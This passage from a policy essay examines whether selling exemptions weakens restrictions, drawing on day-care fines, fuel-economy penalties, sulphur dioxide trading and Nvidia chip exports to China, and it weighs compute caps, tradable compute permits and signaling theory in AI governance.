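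A French city put the policy into practice in its municipal day-care centres, and after a year its results also contradicted those from Haifa. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the centres could still exclude a child as a last resort. Parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen to them, which fits the explanation about information. But the city had also consulted parents and told them about the trouble lateness caused the staff, so the explanation about manners fits nearly as well.

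A chipmaker would learn less from a new fine than the parents did from the notice, because its lawyers already know the maximum penalty. Shame probably matters less to it too. But the explanation about information doesn't require shame. Gneezy and Rustichini's model assumes people are perfectly rational and selfish, which describes a company at least as well as a parent. Lawyers can look up what officials are allowed to do, but they have to guess what officials will do, and a government's first sale of an exemption gives them some evidence.

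The Haifa parents went from no stated penalty to a small one, whereas a government that sells exemptions already has a large stated penalty and then shows that it will accept something smaller. This is perhaps worse for deterrence, since firms revise their expectations downward from a higher level. Still, the doubling of violations in six day-care centres is not a reason to expect the same increase in a new setting. The more useful result for governments is that parents did not return to their earlier punctuality when the fine ended, since a government might otherwise assume it can restore compliance by no longer selling exemptions.

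### Carmakers that paid

The United States has run something like a corporate version of the experiment since 1975, when Congress passed the law behind the Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards. Each carmaker's new vehicles must reach a certain average mileage, and a maker that falls short has owed a penalty per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standards, gave the example of a maker of a million light trucks that missed by 0.3 miles per gallon. At the historical rate of $5.50 per tenth, it would have owed $16.5 million. NHTSA (2016) also noted that few manufacturers had ever paid a penalty. In 2024 the agency set the rate at $17, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*.

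The statute calls this a civil penalty, but it works much like one of Cooter's prices. The charge is small when a maker misses the standard by a little, so its costs don't jump at the legal line. NHTSA (2019) argued that the charge belonged to a "market-based enforcement mechanism" and was not a "penalty, fine, or other sanction" under a law that requires agencies to raise penalties with inflation. The agency had a practical reason to argue this, because it would have kept the rate down. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in August 2020 and held that the charge was a penalty, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

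For decades, only luxury carmakers chose to pay fines for missing fuel economy standards, according to Cooke (2023) in *Automakers Opt Out of Cleaning Up Their Vehicles…But at What Cost?*, a post for an environmental advocacy group. Detroit's three big carmakers faced the same penalty rate but did not choose to pay. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, suggests that they feared for their reputations, worried about shareholder lawsuits, or found the bill too large. If all three had missed the standard by one mile per gallon in 2018, they would have owed a combined $420 million.

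The size of the bill alone is a weak explanation. At $5.50 per tenth of a mile per gallon, missing the standard by one mile per gallon costs BMW and Ford the same $55 per car. A company that sells more cars owes more in total, but it also saves more by not improving them. The $55 matters less on an expensive car, which may be part of the answer. But the fear for reputations suggests that Detroit treated the charge as a penalty while the luxury makers treated it as a price.

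If so, the difference did not last. General Motors paid $128.2 million for the 2016 and 2017 model years, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025). Just Auto reported that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020, in addition to about $400 million for 2016 to 2019. All manufacturers together paid just over $1.1 billion for 2011 to 2020, according to Sidley. Unless the company figures overlap substantially, these two mass-market companies paid well over half of that total, nearly all of it for the second half of the decade.

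This may be a slow version of what happened in Haifa, with respectable companies watching others pay without much consequence and eventually joining them. A more mundane explanation is that the standards tightened while Americans kept buying trucks, so compliance came to cost more than the penalty. Becker's condition predicts that firms will pay in that case. Both explanations could be true, and we can't separate them using the totals.

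In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing fuel economy standards to zero but left the standards in place. The agency then wrote to carmakers that they would owe no fines for any model year back to 2022 (Schwab, 2025, *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022*). A carmaker that had missed the 2022 standard and not yet paid now owed nothing, while a rival that had redesigned its cars to meet it had already spent the money. This is the bottom row of the earlier table, with the price of a late exemption set at zero. Claims Journal reported that Stellantis had supported the change, saying the standards were out of step with the market.

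The agency next proposed weaker standards. Its December 2025 proposal, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (NHTSA, 2025), would reset the level for 2022, then raise it by 0.5 percent a year through the 2026 model year and by 0.25 percent a year after that. The industry's average in 2031 would be about 34.5 miles per gallon, compared with the 50.4 required under the existing rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The final version cleared White House review in August 2026 (Chemnick, *Final CAFE redo coming soon*, 2026).

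In Becker's model, a penalty of zero leaves a firm no financial reason to obey a rule that costs it anything. Actual fuel economy since July 2025 would be a poor test of that prediction, though, because carmakers plan their models years ahead and had good reason to expect looser standards whatever happened to the penalty. Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025) also noted that the government was making electric cars more expensive to sell at the same time.

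For about fifty years, carmakers could pay a penalty instead of meeting the government's standard, and most met it most of the time. A priced penalty can therefore support a restriction for a long while. But once carmakers saw the penalty as a cost of doing business, they could lobby against it as they would any other cost, and Congress could remove it without having to say that the standard was wrong.

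### Chip smuggling and Megaspeed

Regulators calculate every carmaker's average, and day-care teachers see which children are still there, so both cases show how people respond to the size of a penalty when detection is close to certain. A chip smuggler mainly hopes to avoid detection, so the probability of detection in Becker's condition matters much more in that case.

Recent testimony suggests that the chance of detection has been low, or at least unknown. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had said for years that he was certain nobody was smuggling or diverting the company's chips to China, but he lacked that confidence when he testified to the House in December 2026, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). If Nvidia can't vouch for where its chips went, officials with less information will struggle to do so.

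The Senate Banking Committee questioned him two days later about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, cited "troubling reports" that advanced American chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. He called the hearing the start of a "quest for facts", and his opening statement, which set out concerns rather than findings, does not prove that chips were diverted through Megaspeed.

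Scott spoke of firms that "evade or outright violate" the controls, and the difference matters for deterrence. A Chinese developer that rents time on a chip in Malaysia may not be breaking any American rule, depending on who the developer is and what it does with the chip. Where the rental is legal, a heavier penalty for smuggling will not stop it. The government would have to change what the law prohibits, which is the change Cooter expected people to respond to.

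Officials also have to act on what they know. *Nvidia Chips to China* (Lee, 2026) gives a timeline of the warnings about these chips and of what the administration did and did not do. If officials had good information about a diversion and did not act, smugglers would learn that the chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection.

The licensed sales did not change the formal penalty for smuggling or create a late exemption, which can make it profitable to break the rule first and get permission afterwards. An H200 has to pass a test in an American laboratory before it can go to China under licence, and a chip already smuggled into China can't do that. But a cheap settlement after an investigation could have the same effect as a late exemption. If a company caught diverting chips could settle for about the price of a licence, it would have had little reason to apply for one.

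The licensed sales could still make punishment less likely. While the government was refusing nearly all licences for the H200, finding one of the chips in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence that somebody had broken the law. Now the chip might have been sold under licence, so an investigator has to trace it to a particular shipment before drawing any conclusion.

Prosecutors might also find trials harder to win. Another exporter's licence is no legal defence for exporting without one. But a defence lawyer could tell the jury that the government had approved hundreds of thousands of the same chips for China and taken a quarter of their value, and could ask the judge at sentencing how dangerous the chips can be. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when they think the punishment is too harsh, and they could think that of a long prison term for shipping something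 the government sells permission to ship. Scott told the Senate hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", but a prosecutor would have to explain to jurors why the government had allowed some exporters to send them there.

This argument would be much weaker for Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than any the January rule covers. It would also be weak if the government would have refused the buyer. A prosecutor could fairly say that the restriction was always about who gets the chips and under what conditions, and that the smuggler avoided the government's review of both.

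### Whether a legal channel takes customers from smugglers

The best argument that the sales help deterrence is that a buyer who can get a chip legally doesn't need a smuggler. A legal chip comes with a warranty and technical support, and its seller doesn't risk prison. If enough buyers switch, smuggling shrinks and investigators can concentrate on what is left.

The example from the start of this section shows when that would work. If the authorities catch half of all smugglers, the expected penalty is 150 and a licence costs 60, so the firm applies for a licence. If they catch only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to 30 and the firm would rather smuggle, unless the smuggler's markup makes up the difference. A legal channel therefore takes customers from smugglers only where enforcement is already reasonably good, so it can't replace enforcement.

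Firms applied to send far more chips to China than the government approved, but the applications don't show how many of the buyers would otherwise have used smugglers. Tencent and Alibaba are large and closely watched, and without licensed H200s they might have bought Chinese chips or rented American ones abroad. A buyer with links to the Chinese military that expects a refusal has no reason to apply and will still need a smuggler. So the customers who leave the black market are likely to be the ones who worried the government least. Licensed sales may also leave demand for smuggled Blackwell chips in place, since a developer who wants one may not settle for an older H200.

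The sales have also not tested the argument fairly. Beijing limits imports, so a Chinese company that wants a licensed chip is in much the same position as if Washington had refused the license, and Nvidia shipped the chips in volume for only about four months. If smuggling did not fall in that time, that would be weak evidence of how a reliable legal supply would affect it.

Even if the argument is right, it supports granting licences but not charging for them. Any charge that buyers bear makes the legal chip more expensive relative to the smuggled one. In the example with weak enforcement, the firm that smuggles when a licence costs 60 would apply for one if it were free. A government that mainly wanted to put smugglers out of business would approve the safe buyers and charge them as little as it could.

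## Pollution permits: when permission can be sold without weakening the limit

Selling permission does not always weaken a rule, and pollution permits are an example. American power companies have bought and sold the right to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, since 1995. By 2008 they emitted less than half as much as they had in 1990.

Under *cap and trade*, the government decides how much pollution to allow in total and issues allowances that add up to that amount. Each plant must hold one allowance for every ton it emits, and plants can sell each other the allowances they don't need.

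### What trading does to the total

Suppose two power plants emit 60 tons each, and the government wants to cut the total from 120 to 100. Plant A can cut up to 20 tons for $10 a ton, and Plant B can do the same for $40 a ton. The government gives each plant 50 allowances.

If the plants can't trade, each cuts 10 tons, and together they spend $500. If they can trade, Plant A cuts 20 tons and sells its ten spare allowances to Plant B for, say, $25 each. Plant B keeps emitting 60 tons and pays $250 instead of $400. Plant A makes a small profit, and total emissions are still 100 tons.

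| | Plant A emits | Plant B emits | Total | Spent on cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 60 | 120 | $0 |
| Cap of 100, no trading | 50 | 50 | 100 | $500 |
| Cap of 100, with trading | 40 | 60 | 100 | $200 |
| Fee of $5 a ton, no cap | 60 | 60 | 120 | $0 |

With a fee of $5 a ton and no cap, both plants would pay rather than cut. The government would collect $600, but pollution would not fall. A $25 fee would bring the total down to 100 tons, because Plant A would cut. But if the government had misjudged Plant A's costs and they were actually $30 a ton, the $25 fee would not reduce pollution, while the cap would still hold the total at 100 tons.

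A traded allowance is therefore not a purchasable exemption. To emit ten tons more than its share, Plant B pays Plant A to emit ten tons less, whereas Nvidia's 25 percent duty does not pay for a reduction anywhere.

The government could also auction all 100 allowances. The payments would go to the treasury, as they do with the chips, but the limit would hold because the government would have only 100 allowances to sell. So a government can sell permission without weakening a limit, as long as it can't issue more whenever it wants more money.

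### The sulphur dioxide market

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990. It covered some power plants from 1995 and most large fossil-fuel plants from 2000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the program, gave these figures in *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2009).

| Year | Emissions, million tons | New allowances, million |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 17.3 | none |
| 1990 | 15.7 | none |
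| 2000 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 2005 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| 2008 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

In 2000 and 2005 the plants legally emitted more than each year's new allowances covered, because they had saved allowances from earlier years. Between 1995 and 1999 the plants in the program received about 38 million allowances and emitted about 26 million tons, which left nearly 12 million allowances for later. By the end of 2005 the industry had used less than half of them.

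The cap therefore limits total emissions over many years, not in each year. That is fine for acid rain, which does its damage gradually. It would be a poor design for a danger with a sharp threshold, because a firm could save its permits for years and then use them all at once.

A plant that runs short of allowances must pay a penalty and also surrender allowances from the following year, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*. If it emits 1,000 tons too much, it starts the next year 1,000 allowances short and must either cut its emissions further or buy allowances from a plant that has cut its own. Money alone therefore doesn't settle the matter, as it could for a carmaker that missed its mileage standard.

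Compliance has been close to perfect. Power Magazine reported that all 3,572 generating units in the program held enough allowances at a time when emissions had fallen 52 percent from their 1990 level. Every facility also held enough in 2022, according to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity*.

Compliance also cost far less than forecast, but only partly because of trading. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial share of the savings to the earlier deregulation of the railways, which made it cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal to distant power plants.

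The cap explains only part of the fall in emissions. Emissions were already falling in the 1980s, and by 2008 they were well below the number of new allowances, so something other than the cap was holding them down. They fell another 25 percent in 2009, partly because people used less electricity. But the plants' fuel use, measured by heat content, fell only 7.5 percent (EPA 2010), so lower demand accounts for less than a third of the drop in emissions. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2023) describes other federal rules that now apply alongside the program, such as the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule.

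Court decisions and the regulations that followed eventually destroyed the market. Schmalensee and Stavins take this as showing that "what the government gives, the government can take away". Companies that had saved allowances lost out, but the limit on pollution was not weakened. Permit buyers are hurt if the government later tightens the rules, as happened here, whereas the public's concern is that it will loosen them.

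### Prices against quantities

Blinder (1987), in *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts*, argued that tradable "licenses to pollute" can work just as well as fees. That is true if the government knows everybody's costs, since it can then find a fee that produces the same result as any cap. In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the government has to guess. His result is

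Δ = (σ² / 2C''²)(B'' + C'')

He measured the good that the government wants more of, such as clean air, so the symbols mean the following:

- Δ is the expected advantage of setting a price over fixing a quantity. If it is negative, fixing the quantity is better.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit of clean air.
- C'' is how fast that marginal cost rises as firms supply more. It is positive.
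- B'' is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes. It is negative, because each extra unit of clean air is worth less than the one before. It is strongly negative when harm rises steeply as the air gets dirtier.

In the formula, σ²/2C'' is the average saving from a price, which lets firms clean up less when cleaning up turns out to be expensive. But the amount of clean air then misses the target, which adds σ²B''/2C''², a loss because B'' is negative.

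Suppose σ² is 4 and C'' is 1. If B'' is −0.5, harm rises gently and Δ is 1, so a price is better. If B'' is −3, harm rises steeply and Δ is −4, so a fixed quantity is better. A larger σ² increases the advantage of the better option but doesn't change which option is better.

Weitzman's example of harm that rises steeply with pollution is a river that is almost too dirty to swim in. A little more pollution makes it useless to swimmers, so the government needs to hit its target exactly. A price on pollution will miss the target, because it leaves the amount of pollution to firms whose costs the government doesn't know.

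In a footnote to the same article, Weitzman wrote that if the executive sets prices and the legislature sets quantities, prices will be more flexible but may carry "more danger of caving in to special interest groups". The president's bargaining with Nvidia over the chip rate fits that concern.

### Whether catastrophic AI risk has that shape

Suppose a catastrophe follows once China has a certain number of advanced chips. Chips below that number do no harm and the next one does an enormous amount, so at first sight a fixed limit looks far safer than a price. Weitzman gives a similar example, the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence.

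This assumes that officials know roughly where the threshold is. If they think it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 million and 10 million chips, each chip in that range adds the same expected harm. B'' is then zero, and by the formula a price works better than a limit. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the right price is about $1.1 million a chip. If officials think there is only a 1 percent chance that such a threshold exists, the right price is about $11,000 a chip, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

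Fixing a quantity doesn't avoid this problem, because, as Weitzman pointed out, the government needs the same information to choose the right quantity as to choose the right price. But he also noticed that Δ, the advantage of prices over quantities, can become hugely negative in many situations and hugely positive in very few, and he thought planners who wanted to avoid very bad mistakes would often prefer quantities. That preference seems right when a mistake can't be undone. A government that fixes a quantity also knows in advance how many licensed chips it will let through, which it would learn only afterwards if it set a price.

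His comparison also assumes that officials choose the best price they can. The 25 percent duty came from haggling over what Nvidia would pay, so even a strong general case for prices would do little to justify it.

A cap also needs a unit. A ton of sulphur dioxide is an imperfect one, since a ton that falls on a lake does more damage than one that blows out to sea, but it does measure the pollutant. The usual candidate for AI is compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls compute thresholds one of the best available ways to identify models that may be dangerous. But identifying models for closer review is much easier than measuring how dangerous they are.

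The danger posed by a unit of compute also changes over time. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer short of good chips because of American export rules, found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the usual cost. As developers become more efficient, a cap on compute would have to keep shrinking to stop the danger from growing.

One alternative is to limit the risk directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, suggests that the government could eventually require each company to stay below, for example, a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. This comes closer to capping the harm itself, but the assessors would have to rely on judgement, and companies would press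 them for low estimates. The group also warns that a government could use such estimates to punish a company it disliked. The group thinks corruption would be easier to spot under a compute rule, because a company has either used the compute or not.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, but I think a limit based on it is more credible than one based on risk estimates. Risk estimates measure the right thing but are easy to manipulate, whereas compute is easy to count, so outsiders can at least see when an official has made an exception.

 

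Trading adds a further difficulty when the units aren't interchangeable. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis and finds that fixed limits for each source can work better than tradable ones in that case. If a careful developer sells compute permits to a careless one, the danger goes up even though total compute stays the same.

### Indulgences and litter

Some critics object to selling permission even when the cap holds. Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compared green taxes and charges to the indulgences that the medieval church sold to reduce a sinner's punishment after death, and thought the same objections applied.

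*Market Based Solutions* recounts Goodin's objection that a government selling "rights to destroy nature" is, like the church, selling something that isn't its to sell. Economists can reply that power plants used to pollute for free, so a government that issues permits for less pollution than they used to emit is protecting nature better than before, whoever owns it.

The comparison also suggests that payment can't make a wrong act right. Economists answer that some pollution is acceptable, since a society that allowed none would have to give up most of its electricity. Blinder wrote of an "efficient quantity of pollution". On this view, emissions below that level are not wrong, so a government that sells permits for them is not selling forgiveness.

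Another objection is that indulgences are unfair because the rich can afford more of them than the poor. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* rejects this objection along with the others. Caney and Hepburn (2011) disagree in *Carbon trading*, which examines ethical objections to emissions trading and doubts about whether it works. They conclude that only the objections about distribution are sound, and they think these are a reason to reform carbon markets, not to abolish them.

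Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, made a different argument in the New York Times in December 1997, opposing the United States' demand at the Kyoto climate conference that countries be able to trade rights to pollute. RealClearBooks' *Corruptions of Commodification* (2012) summarises his case.

Sandel thought harming the planet should carry a stigma, and he compared emissions trading to letting people pay to litter. Economists reply that littering is always objectionable but emitting carbon dioxide is not, since people do it whenever they breathe out. They argue that only total emissions matter, and that trading permits does not change the total.

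He also argued that rich countries could buy their way out of the duty to cut their own emissions. But if a rich country pays a poorer one to make the cut instead, the effect on the atmosphere is the same.

Sandel's last argument was that letting countries buy their way out of cuts would undermine the sense of shared sacrifice they need for later cooperation. This is a prediction about politics, and the replies to it are less decisive. Trading makes cuts cheaper, which may make countries more willing to promise large ones. *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997), a reply published soon afterwards, defended trading as a responsible way to confront global warming. Sandel has since softened his view somewhat, according to FEE's *What Money Can't Buy* (2013), but he still worries that a global market in pollution would make habits of restraint harder to build.

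The economists' best reply to Sandel works less well for chips. Until January 2026, American officials refused H200 shipments to China by default. That policy treated every shipment as objectionable, like litter. The government could decide that only the total number of chips shipped matters, but then it would need to set a limit on that total.

### Whether prices drive out moral motives

Sandel (2013) argues more generally that market reasoning has spread into parts of life that other norms used to govern. The evidence on whether prices displace those norms is mixed. The parents in Haifa came late more often once they could pay for it, but later surveys and a French city's experience suggested otherwise.

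In environmental policy, the worry is often about carbon offsets, which people buy to cancel out their own emissions. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Offsetting Green Guilt* reports that many observers expect buyers to take another flight or choose a bigger car. This is a fear rather than a finding, and it concerns a system with no cap, where people can buy as many offsets as they like.

The sulphur program is better evidence about companies. If buying allowances had taught power companies that pollution rules were negotiable, we would expect some of them to have tried to emit more than they had paid for. Their near-perfect compliance suggests that they did not draw that lesson. It tells us little about whether they felt morally obliged to comply, though, because on-site monitoring and a penalty that went beyond a fine would have given them enough self-interested reason to do so.

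A cap can also prevent moral restraint from reducing total emissions, even if people remain just as willing to hold back. If the manager of Plant A cuts another ten tons out of concern for the forests and sells the spare allowances, another plant will emit those ten tons. The total falls only if somebody leaves allowances unused. EPA notes that anyone may buy allowances, so a concerned outsider could buy some and leave them unused. Under a similar scheme for AI, a developer that decided against a dangerous training run would make its permits available to a less scrupulous rival, unless it kept them unused.

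### Proposals to trade compute

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the largest training runs. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them in each period, and let developers trade permits. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the cap.

The permits would also carry a risk weight, based on independent evaluators' assessment of each developer's safeguards. A developer with better safeguards would get a lower weight and need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. This would reward spending that reduces the danger, so the developer would not be buying an exemption.

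But changing the weights can loosen the cap without adding permits. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits and every developer needs one per unit of compute. If evaluators later halve every developer's weight, the same permits cover 200 units. That is reasonable if developers really have become twice as safe, but if they have only become better at passing evaluations, the limit has doubled with no gain in safety. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby over the weights, and an official could quietly sell a favour by adjusting them.

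Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay under the threshold. He argues that imperfect pricing is better than none, and cites the European carbon market, which began in 2005 with too many permits and a price crash. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent. This is encouraging evidence that governments can repair a bad cap, but it applies only to harms that leave time for repairs.

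Bornstein and Bedi instead want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, so their scheme covers the compute that companies use to run models for customers, but not training. Each company would get free allowances equal to its output multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. They prove that a company in their model does less computing when allowances have a price, because each calculation then costs the company the value of the allowance it uses up as well as the expense of running it.

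The scheme works like a fee and, like a fee, doesn't cap total computing. Allowances grow with output, so the total can keep rising as long as companies become more efficient. This is deliberate, because the scheme is designed not to hold back growth, but it means the scheme would fail as a safety limit.

The largest proposal is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States, China and other countries cap their production of robots and AI compute, sell permits to the highest bidders, and let companies trade them. The revenue goes to citizens as a dividend. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes a price of about $200,000 per robot permit in 2032.

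The cap in this plan is firm, but it lets production grow fourfold each year, so after five years the limit would be about a thousand times higher. According to the review, the caps would probably be the hardest part to negotiate, because China would object to equal limits per person and the United States to limits based on what each country already has. Countries would also argue about what counts as a robot.

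Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, analyse the permits as a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They argue that the permits are harder to evade than ordinary taxes because companies must pay before they build anything. However, the dividend creates a risk for the cap. The review puts the dividend at $45,000 a person in 2032, and voters who receive that much from permit sales might well press their government to sell more. They could be disappointed, because extra permits would also lower the price, but their pressure would still make it harder for the government to tighten the limit.

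### The chip sales by the standards of the sulphur market

The sulphur program depended above all on a fixed total. Congress wrote a cap of 8.95 million tons a year into law, and no company could pay to raise it. No payment can raise the H200 limit either, but that limit rises and falls with American sales. If Nvidia sells 2 million chips at home, it may apply to send 1 million to China. If it sells 4 million, it may apply to send 2 million, even though the extra American sales don't make a Chinese data centre any less dangerous.

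Power plants could trade permits because a ton of pollution from one plant was roughly equivalent to a ton from another. Chips are less interchangeable because the risk they pose depends heavily on who has them. The Bureau of Industry and Security sensibly reviews each buyer for this reason, so willingness to pay can't decide where the chips should go.

Measurement is also harder for chips than for pollution. An American laboratory can check what leaves the country, much as a monitor on a smokestack does, but the harm depends on what happens to a chip over several years in a place that American inspectors can't freely visit.

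When a power plant emits more than its permits allow, it has to make up the excess the following year. But a chip smuggled into China doesn't reduce the number that Nvidia may ship there legally, so the total rises.

Anyone could join the market that set the price of a sulphur allowance, and EPA holds an auction every year partly to make the price public, whereas the president and Nvidia's chief executive settled the chip rate between themselves. Changing the sulphur cap also required an act of Congress because the cap was set by statute, but the executive branch loosened the chip rule in January 2026 and tightened it again in November.

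The government could have followed the sulphur market more closely by announcing that it would license, say, 300,000 H200s for China in 2026, screening the buyers, and auctioning the licences to those it approved. The Treasury might have earned as much this way, although the ban on licence fees and the Constitution's Export Clause might have prevented the auction. People who think that no advanced chips should go to China would still have objected, but the government would have had to say how many chips it considered safe to export.

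## Signaling: what others infer from a sale

A restriction suggests to other countries how dangerous a government thinks an activity is and what that government will give up to stop it. An ally deciding whether to copy an export control usually knows less about the risk than the government that wrote it, so it watches what that government does. If the US government had announced how many H200s it considered safe to send to China, other countries would have learned something more precise about the danger than they can from a restriction alone.

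When a government sells an exemption from a chip restriction, observers may decide that the chip was less dangerous than they had thought. That would give them no reason to doubt the next restriction. Or they may decide that the government never cared about the danger as much as it claimed, and would then probably doubt its other restrictions too.

### Costly signals

A government that doesn't care about a danger can make the same speeches as one that does, so observers look for actions that only a sincere government would take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can *tie hands* by ensuring that he will suffer later if he fails to follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking. Or he can *sink costs* by spending at the start, as when he mobilises troops.

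In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A government that makes a ban hard to lift faces a milder version of this drawback, because it will be stuck with the ban if the product turns out to be harmless.

Many real signals fit neither type neatly. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, which costs money to build and then more every year to run. Quek calls the later payments *installment costs*. An export ban works in much the same way. Each quarter that the United States refused to license chips for China, it gave up tax on Nvidia's lost sales and some goodwill from a powerful company. The longer it refused, the more reason others had to think it took the danger seriously. But a government can stop incurring installment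 costs whenever it likes, and Quek notes that it may also have to tie its hands before anyone will rely on the signal.

A government that sells exemptions earns revenue by granting them. The duty on the chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 would have been about $600 million. Considering the duty alone, a government should have accepted it only if it expected the chips to do less than $600 million of harm. Observers who see the sale can infer that officials put the harm below whatever they were getting in return. That may have included more than the duty, since the administration also hoped to keep Chinese developers on American technology.

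The 2018 ban on licence fees constrained officials to some extent. If the courts accept the import duty as a way round it, a similar ban in a future law will reassure people less.

Quek also ran experiments on how the size of a signal's cost affects how much it persuades people. Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs all made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but a low cost did no better than none. If governments react the same way, a restriction that cost whoever imposed it very little was never a persuasive signal, so selling exemptions from it loses little credibility.

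### How far confidence should fall

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a limit is about security and a 30 percent chance that it is a bargaining chip. The observer also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a security-minded government would sell exemptions and an 80 percent chance that a bargaining one would. The government then sells an exemption.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives

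0.7 × 0.1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 23 percent.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 governments with such a limit, 700 care about security, and 70 of those sell exemptions. The other 300 are bargaining, and 240 of those sell exemptions. So only 70 of the 310 sellers care about security.

Now suppose new evidence shows that the item is less dangerous than everyone thought, so a security-minded government would sell with probability 0.5. A sale then lowers confidence only to 59 percent.

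| What the observer sees | Probability if security-minded | Probability if bargaining | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sale with no new evidence | 0.1 | 0.8 | 23% |
| A sale after evidence of less danger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 59% |
| A refusal to sell, with no new evidence | 0.9 | 0.2 | 91% |

The probabilities are invented, but the table shows why published reasons matter. Confidence in the government falls 47 points after a sale without a good reason and 11 points after the same sale with one. The table also shows that a government gains credibility when it turns down a tempting offer.

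Outsiders need to be able to check the government's reasons for a sale, because a government that was bargaining would publish reasons too. They can check part of the case for the H200 by comparing the chip with Nvidia's newer ones. The timing was less reassuring, because the president announced the sale and the rate more than a month before the government published the export rule explaining the conditions.

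Evidence that a chip is safe also explains only why a government would permit the export, not why it would charge for it. A government that cared about security and had concluded that the H200 was harmless could have licensed it for free, as the 2018 law seems to require. The 0.5 in the example is the probability of selling permission, not just of granting it, so it may be too high for the chip deal.

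How a government charges can also matter. According to BigGo Finance, Huang called the demand for a share of revenue unusual but said the company would comply if the rule followed proper procedures and applied to the whole industry. A published rate for everyone looks more like policy than a private deal does, though a government can also bargain with a whole industry.

Later actions can restore some of the lost confidence. In mid-November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls, and BigGo Finance reports that the new limits reach data centres in third countries that rent computing power to China. If a security-minded government were three times as likely as a bargaining one to do that, an observer whose confidence had dropped from 70 to 23 percent would raise it to about 47 percent.

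### Empty threats and later ones

Political scientists have tested whether governments draw conclusions like these, though they have mostly studied threats that a government failed to carry out. In *Sending a Message*, Peterson examined American threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000. He found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down against another target, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions on a target that resisted.

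*Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg 2008) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Kleinberg scored governments on how consistently they had carried out earlier sanctions threats when the target stood firm, then looked at 275 cases. A threat from a government with an average record had a 29 percent chance of winning concessions or a settlement, compared with 38 percent when the record was one standard deviation better. A better record helped noticeably, but most threats still failed.

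Kleinberg also found that threats worked less well when the government making them depended more on trade with the target. Raising that dependence by one standard deviation cut the chance of success from 29 to 22 percent, presumably because the target doubted that the government would hurt itself by following through. A government that collects a quarter of the value of each chip sold to China has more to lose from stopping the sales, so its threats to stop them may be less believable.

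Kleinberg found that in trade disputes, contrary to the theory, a stronger record of imposing sanctions in earlier disputes was associated with less success. Kleinberg suggests that targets may suspect such a government of wanting the sanctions because they protect its own industries. If the sanctions are coming anyway, the target gains nothing by giving in. This explanation is a guess, but a government that sells exemptions could face the same suspicion. If Chinese officials think the chip limits exist to raise money, they have no reason to offer better safeguards against military use, since payment would get the chips released.

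The United States had a mixed reputation on this subject long before the chip sales. In the early 1990s it repeatedly threatened to withdraw China's normal trading status over human rights but never did, and in May 1994 President Clinton committed to renewing the status without conditions. Kleinberg quotes an economist who warned two years later that the government must not be seen as "selling out to its export interests". An observer who remembered this might have started well below 70 percent, with less confidence to lose in 2025.

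### Relief for changed conduct and relief for payment

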